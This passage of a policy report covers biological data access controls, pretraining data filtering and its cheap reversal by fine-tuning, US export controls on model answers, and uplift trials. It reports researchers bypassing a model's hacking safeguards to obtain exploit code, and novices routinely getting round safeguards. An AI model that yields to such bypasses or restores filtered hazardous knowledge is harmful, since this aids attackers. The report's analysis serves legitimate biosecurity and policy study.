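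Some of the other measures are not ready. Watermarks tend not to survive editing or laboratory work, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that data may be impossible to keep hidden throughout a project from the people who run the computers. Recognising users by how they type requires tracking each one for months, which seems impractical for visiting virologists.

Bloomfield and colleagues say the vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0, but give no figure. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) provide a rough guide in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. In the public protein collection they used, proteins from viruses that infect humans made up 0.11 per cent of entries, and all viral proteins with their close relatives made up 4.8 per cent. The share covered by BDL-1 would fall between these figures. The scheme would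 also apply only to newly created data, so data already in public databases would not have to be removed.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules. Scientists leading a project would classify their data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Deadlines and appeals matter because the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions seem arbitrary.

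Bloomfield and colleagues would rather not leave the scheme to NIH, because NIH would be judging research it pays for and its rules usually apply only to the institutions it funds. The board's rules would apply to every scientist, including those in companies.

The definitions of the levels still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because people can easily disagree about that. They use the same phrase in their own definitions, but expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. That would be clearer, but a list can miss a new threat, as the EU's control list did with H7N9.

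### Experiments with filtering

The levels will only work if withholding the restricted data substantially limits what a model can do. Researchers can test this by training the same model with and without certain data and comparing the results.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a small AI model to score every training document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained pairs of language models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics was 33.7 per cent without filtering and 30.8 per cent with it. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering reduced accuracy above chance by about a third. Scores on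 harmless tests, such as prose, code and general knowledge, did not fall significantly.

That is a modest result, mainly because even the unfiltered model had learned very little. Deciding what to remove was also harder than expected. A larger model with written instructions classified the team's test documents best, but AI had written those documents. When the researchers added this classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They did not test whether someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data.

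O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each. Their stricter filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. A less strict version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last phase. They measured the effect with questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test.

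The filtered models scored no better than chance when each answer was evaluated without the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

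However, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of that length costs only about $50 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use hazardous information included in the question. The models did well on a set of 1,000 biology questions when given a paper abstract that contained the answer. Filtering therefore offers much less protection when a model can search the web. But a company that keeps its weights private could use this ability to serve trusted users, by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge that only they can access.

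More precise filters may do less harm to a model's usefulness for legitimate users. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents suppressed the unwanted ability just as well and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

### The protein study

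Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, applied the same approach to biological models. Two of them had also helped write the February proposal. The team trained ESM-2, a widely used type of protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some versions on all the data and others on data from which they had removed viral proteins. The removals ranged from only the proteins of human-infecting viruses to every viral protein and its close relatives.

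Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in the hidden parts of viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Models of the two largest sizes also became significantly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The researchers scored these predictions by how well their ranking of mutations matched the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's score by 0.124 on average. Scores fell more for bigger models because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between the smallest and largest size, scores on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones.

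Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. It was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had become worse at predicting mutations. In nine sets of measurements on the influenza family, the loss was just 0.018. ESM-2 is better at retroviruses than at any other family, and filtering cannot remove an ability the model would have lacked anyway. It is therefore unclear how well filtering would work on a model that was good at predicting flu mutations, which would raise concerns like those over the H5N1 papers.

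The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Fine-tuning the models on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on an advanced AI chip and cost between $47 and $79. A model about a fifth of that size had regained the ability to fill in proteins from influenza A and most other human-infecting viruses by the first check, which works out at about $2 or less. These figures exclude the work of finding the sequences, but most of the sequences are public.

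Evo 2 has similar weaknesses. Some of the researchers who wrote the February proposal fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses and found that the model became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. Scale AI tested models of this kind with Princeton University and other partners, and concluded that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model and that common techniques can recover it.

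Filtering is therefore a weak safeguard for an open-weight model as long as anyone can download the missing data. This strengthens the case for controlling the data itself, as does another finding by Maiwald and colleagues. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the model's performance on the others hardly changed, so it seems to need data on a family to handle that family well.

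But withholding data would not stop an attacker completely. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins brought it 63 per cent of the way to the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations, though only 33 per cent on a second set of tests. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

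### Public data and copies abroad

Thousands of viral genomes are already public, and developers spread them further when they share training data, as they do for 46 per cent of biological models by Epoch AI's count. Those proposing restrictions reply that they want to control the data that is still scarce. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of functional data as one of the current barriers to more capable models. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote both papers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

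This is a good answer if functional data is the bottleneck. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that they would have to revise the levels if sequences turned out to be enough. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

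Controls in one country would also do little if laboratories elsewhere published the same measurements. According to notes for a podcast with Pannu and Bloomfield, *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, most of the data in the higher levels comes from the United States, which would give American rules considerable reach at first. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that in the longer run the scheme will work only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to do so because none gains from the spread of such capabilities.

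That seems too optimistic. BWC members have struggled to agree on how to mention a voluntary code of conduct, and many of them would see an American board deciding who may study a virus as another closed club. Some American proposals would add to the suspicion. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls on the government to keep bulk and sensitive biological data from China, partly because China does not share its own. Governments may also hold data that outsiders don't know about. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model could learn from such data.

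### The cost to medicine

Vaccine developers need functional data too, and WHO considers the sharing of pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the burden by covering only new data, giving qualified researchers access and setting deadlines. They also argue that common data standards would help model developers, who complain about messy and incompatible datasets. If dangerous data were controlled, developers could release more models openly with less worry about what others might add to them.

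The scheme is hardest to apply to a new disease. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the scheme but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and speed matters most before that decision. The genome of the new coronavirus appeared online in the second week of January 2020, nearly three weeks before WHO declared an international emergency. Automatically exempting any newly discovered human virus would be safer for public health, but it would also release some of the data the scheme is meant to protect.

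### Data that machines produce

The scheme also depends on functional data remaining expensive and difficult to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling data is promising because AI is now easy to get, while producing biological data still takes money and expertise. But Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues had pointed out in 2025 that automated machines, including in cloud laboratories, could do a growing share of this work. If a customer could order thousands of measurements over the internet, restricting access to existing data would achieve much less.

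The board would revise the new rules regularly. The rules would cover private laboratories, so a cloud laboratory in the United States would have to classify its measurements. A laboratory abroad, or a well-funded group with its own robots, could ignore the rules.

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative supports tiered access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, but says it is still unclear whether controls need to cover only human pathogens or much more of biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes that reviewers weigh risks and benefits before training begins if a developer plans to use sensitive biological data or can expect a model to have a dangerous capability. This review would also cover developers who combined public datasets, but only if they came forward.

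### Adoption so far

No government or data repository appears to have adopted these levels by early December 2026. Pannu told Axios in February that, without expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, some leading developers were making their best guess and voluntarily leaving out viral data. In May, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) was still proposing a framework for managed access to American biological data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, also made recommendations for governing biological data.

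Data repositories would be a natural place to start restricting access, because developers get much of their data from them. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), American guidance says that repositories for federally funded research should be open, but that they may protect sensitive data and should match their security to its sensitivity. A repository could perhaps rely on this guidance to vet people who want certain viral data. It would still have to decide for itself which data to protect, and scientists who disliked the checks could deposit their results elsewhere.

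Research funders may be able to set rules the fastest. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that if Congress does not act, NIH or similar bodies abroad could write the first rules, as NIH did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. NIH already vets people who request human genetic data, though it does so to protect privacy rather than to prevent weapons development. Conditions on NIH grants would cover many university laboratories but miss much of the private sector.

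Until then, the choice remains with developers, and outsiders can rarely check what they did. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' public statements on filtering and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

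## US export controls on AI models and their answers

Even if developers remove dangerous data from a model's training set, the model may still infer dangerous information from what remains. If an American company's model does this for a user abroad, the company may have exported controlled technology without a licence. Until 2026 this was mostly a question for specialists. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

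### Whether an answer can be an export

Two US agencies license exports of technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use technology. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data on the weapons and other military items in the US Munitions List. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article by researchers from the Law Reform Institute, argues that both sets of rules already apply to what a model writes.

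They argue from the rules' definitions of controlled information, which both depend on what the information is for, such as developing or producing a listed item, and not on who or what produced it. Plans for a missile guidance system would therefore need a licence whether an engineer drew them or a model generated them. Zhang and Henderson argue much the same about Restricted Data.

An export also requires an exporter, which the EAR defines as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. A user in China who asks an American model for controlled data is the recipient, so the researchers conclude that the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. That company decides whether to screen users, block certain answers or offer the model at all. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of fault,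 so the company could be liable even if the user had manipulated the model into answering. The definition fits imperfectly because it assumes a person who decides to send a particular item, while a company running a chatbot decides only to answer questions in general. The researchers also limit this reasoning to closed models run by their own developers, since an open-weight model may be running on someone else's computer in another country.

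Just Security gives three reasons why the public-domain exemption will not always cover a model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text, which is exempt. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. Second, the ITAR version covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, so a fact from a public website may be exempt under the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR. Third, a company that sends an answer to one user has not published it, since publication means making information available to the public at large.

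Suppose that the former colleague who e-mailed the German engineer about lining a chemical reactor asks an American chatbot instead. If the model repeats a passage from a textbook, the answer needs no licence because the passage is already published. But the model might use a dozen papers on corrosion and the user's description of what went wrong last time to work out a new procedure for the feature that put the reactor on the control list. On the researchers' reading, the company would then have exported controlled technology, probably without knowing it.

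The argument seems sound, but it may cover fewer answers than it appears to. The researchers describe the EAR as covering "necessary" information, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulations say "required", which limits them to technology peculiarly responsible for an item's listed features. A lot of general engineering advice would fail that test, even if it greatly helped a weapons programme. Neither agency had issued guidance on the question when the researchers wrote.

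### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The researchers also tested whether models produce such information in practice. Working with a specialist who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fall under the ITAR, they asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions covering several categories of the Munitions List. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

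The tests may understate the problem, because the researchers did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They cite a finding that professional testers can do so more than 70 per cent of the time. The tests may also overstate it, because nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct. Accuracy also matters legally, since incorrect instructions are unlikely to count as necessary for producing a weapon. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and did not measure how often models give such answers.

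They have not disclosed which categories they tested, to avoid showing people where to look. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot repeat the work as a result. The Munitions List includes some nuclear, chemical and biological items alongside missiles, aircraft and much else, so the result could apply to any of these.

### Why a company cannot check every answer

An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, but a chatbot has to reply in seconds. The decision also depends on who receives the information. In an example from Just Security, the same transfer may need no licence if the recipient is a Canadian in Canada, could be a deemed export if the recipient is a South African in the United States, and could be illegal if the recipient is a Russian in Russia. A company usually knows only what its users tell it and where they seem to be connecting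 from, and users can falsify both.

The company would also have to check whether each answer had already been published, which could mean searching an entire technical literature every time. Its existing filters flag requests that seem dangerous. They do not check for prior publication, and they may miss controlled data in an ordinary coding task or a piece of fiction.

That leaves companies with two other options, both bad. The first is to block entire subjects, but the two sets of rules cover so much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing that the models would lose much of their value to honest engineers. Customers could then turn to Chinese developers, who do not face comparable restrictions. BIS can relax a control when foreign suppliers offer something similar, but it does so item by item, which does not work well for a model that can answer questions about thousands of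 items. The second option is to keep running the models as they do now and hope that no agency penalises them.

The problem is easier to solve within AI companies. A foreign engineer at an AI laboratory may use an early model that has few safeguards, and if the model gave that engineer controlled information, the answer would be a deemed export. Universities and defence contractors already manage this risk with "technology control plans", which set out who may use which systems, what the organisation records and how it trains its staff. An AI company can do the same because it knows who its employees are.

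For public models, the researchers want the two agencies to focus on the most sensitive fields, set strict expectations there and accept that filters will sometimes fail. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be obvious candidates because they involve relatively few subjects and could cause so much harm. The agencies would still have to tell companies what to block.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

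A model's weights are simpler to control, because they are a file that someone has to send. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list for the first time. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send weights anywhere in the world if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the United States' closest allies were exempt if they stored the weights securely, but officials would normally refuse licences for companies based elsewhere.

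The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models weaker than the best open one, presumably because requiring a licence achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model. It would also not have restricted models' answers, since someone who uses a model through a website never receives the weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown writes only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the Commerce Department had no working entry for AI models on its control list when it decided to act against a model the following year.

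### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June 2026. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

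Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. Foreign persons were those who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

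Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground fits the letter well. The intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

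Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all users. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, one of the difficulties the Law Reform Institute's researchers had described. Americans therefore lost access too, although the letter did not restrict them.

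The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find, and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban kept very little from foreign hackers, but the company ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned soon after the letter that almost everything publicly known about the dispute was secondhand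 and much of it came from people with something at stake.

The dispute was about hacking, and officials did not accuse either model of giving out knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It shows that the government is willing to use a licence requirement to cut off foreign users from an AI model, but it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a dangerous answer about a virus. They might have a better legal basis for controlling weapons knowledge, because the catch-all clauses on weapons programmes also let the department tell a company that it needs a licence. Under those clauses, it would still be unclear whether using a model is an export.

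### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

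Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because it had a short list of known users, while Fable was open to the public. The government approved that list in two weeks, which nobody had managed to do for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The restriction was nominally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so the request was probably hard to refuse.

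The department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases, including for future models.

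Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it admitted that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards for testing, though it had already worked with the government on such tests for nearly two years.

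The government got a better filter and more cooperation, but shut out every user for almost three weeks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. For example, an order to fix the filter by a certain date might have achieved as much with less disruption. According to Sacks, though, officials had first asked for a fix.

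### Why lawyers called the letter novel

According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's letter for the first time treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item and access to the model over the internet as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government could have been trying to control the weights, the dangerous answers or any use of the model, and that the legal case is different for each.

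Export controls fit the weights best, because the weights are plainly technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Controlling dangerous answers would follow the Law Reform Institute's theory, and Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers them. The company would clearly have released an answer, because the user receives it. However, the letter did not mention answers or name any listed item that the models could help someone develop. A ban on all foreign use would also cover answers about recipes and homework. To justify such a ban on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

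The letter applied to any use of the models, which conflicted with the department's own earlier statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. These opinions, which cloud companies had relied on for years, were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees an answer but learns nothing directly about the weights.

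The government's best reply is probably that a competitor can copy part of what the weights contain by training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is useful but may underrate how well distillation works. Even so, distillation would hardly justify banning someone from asking one question, though it would justify limits on customers who send huge numbers of queries.

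The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending in Congress at the end of June, would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. That is a reasonable inference, although legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. Even under the Act, BIS would have to show that a particular model was a controlled item. The argument about answers does not depend on the Act, because an answer that contains controlled technology reaches the user however the law classifies the service that produced it.

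### The lawsuit and the missing rule

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

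Legion also claimed that the model and its answers are "informational materials", like books and films, which a separate economic sanctions law protects from government control. This claim looks weaker because the 2018 Act contains no such protection.

The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on anything since. American judges normally refuse to decide a dispute that is over, but they make an exception if the defendant could easily do the same thing again. Legion could argue that the exception applies because the department might send another letter. If the case ends without a judgment, the legal question will stay open, as it did after the lawsuits over *The Progressive* and Fouchier's export licence.

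There is no general rule either. The House members had asked Lutnick whether the department would send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would go through public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control widely. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could do so by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern, using the temporary category on its control list for technologies it has not yet classified. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have done this.

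In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) describes it as a measure on advanced chips and servers, and its announcement does not mention access to AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the licence requirement applies to the hardware, which BIS clearly has the power to control, the bureau could regulate remote use without claiming that the use itself is an export.

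Without a rule, a developer cannot tell what would prompt a letter like the one Anthropic received. Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic relied on the first standard when it pointed to what other models could do. The second is easier for officials to apply, because they don't have to track every competing model, and it has some appeal when the harm would be irreversible. But it could cover nearly every advanced model, and a control on American models does little good if a foreign open-weight model gives the same answer. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

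## Company filters on nuclear and biological questions

US agencies have given AI companies little guidance on which technical answers they may export, so the companies mostly decide which questions to block. In 2025 several large developers added filters to new models because, after testing them, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. The filters also block questions from students, doctors and engineers. Whether the filters are justified despite this depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with other available means, usually an internet search.

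### Tests at a desk

AI models do very well on written tests of hazardous biology. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But a model's score does not show what an untrained person could do with its help. That is hard to measure, partly because researchers who studied real weapons work might break national security laws or the weapons treaties. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, and companies and governments withhold some of the results.

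In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only ordinary web search. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one coding task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025.

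Across eight sets of problems, the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. On a virology test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2 per cent. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than novices with models, and the models alone scored higher than either group, so many novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models.

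The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which all participants had received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper, not find it, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, much of the models' uplift comes from finding and explaining the right literature. That would be further evidence that public information can still be hard to use.

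Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting round the safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure includes everyone whose written responses showed no sign of difficulty. Only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its stricter protections against weapons misuse.

### Tests in a laboratory

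Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and the evidence that AI models help with that is much thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the other half had only the internet.

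Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent) and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

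Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found mixed support for the view that tacit knowledge is the harder barrier, which the trial had seemed to confirm. In one task, 56 people with models had apparently ordered the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. Poor laboratory skill could explain only some of these failures, because only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials with the right method. The models had often given bad advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

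Model errors therefore explain part of the failure, and that obstacle is disappearing. But more than half of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They point to the thousands of students who learn such skills every year, but most of them have teachers and equipment and don't need to work in secret.

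Neither the trial nor the reanalysis tested how hard it is to obtain materials, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. An attacker would have to find equipment and regulated materials without attracting attention. A model can offer advice on this but cannot supply the equipment or materials.

Amazon tested uplift across more kinds of weapon. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used only web search, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing how each had been written. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically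 significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard, and after further training and filtering the model no longer exceeded it. The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone design a bomb. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

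### The newest models

The models in the published trials are already old. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but did not reach the company's next threshold, which concerns new ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That September, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model's successor, urged the company to run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

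Developers now also test whether models can do an expert's work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one OpenAI test in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out part of a laboratory project in simulation. Such tests matter because trained people may gain more than novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), users with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

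Some developers have also started comparing new models with existing ones. In a small trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, using either the company's new model or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a fair way to judge what one more release would add. But if every developer uses the best available model as its baseline, each release may look nearly harmless while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

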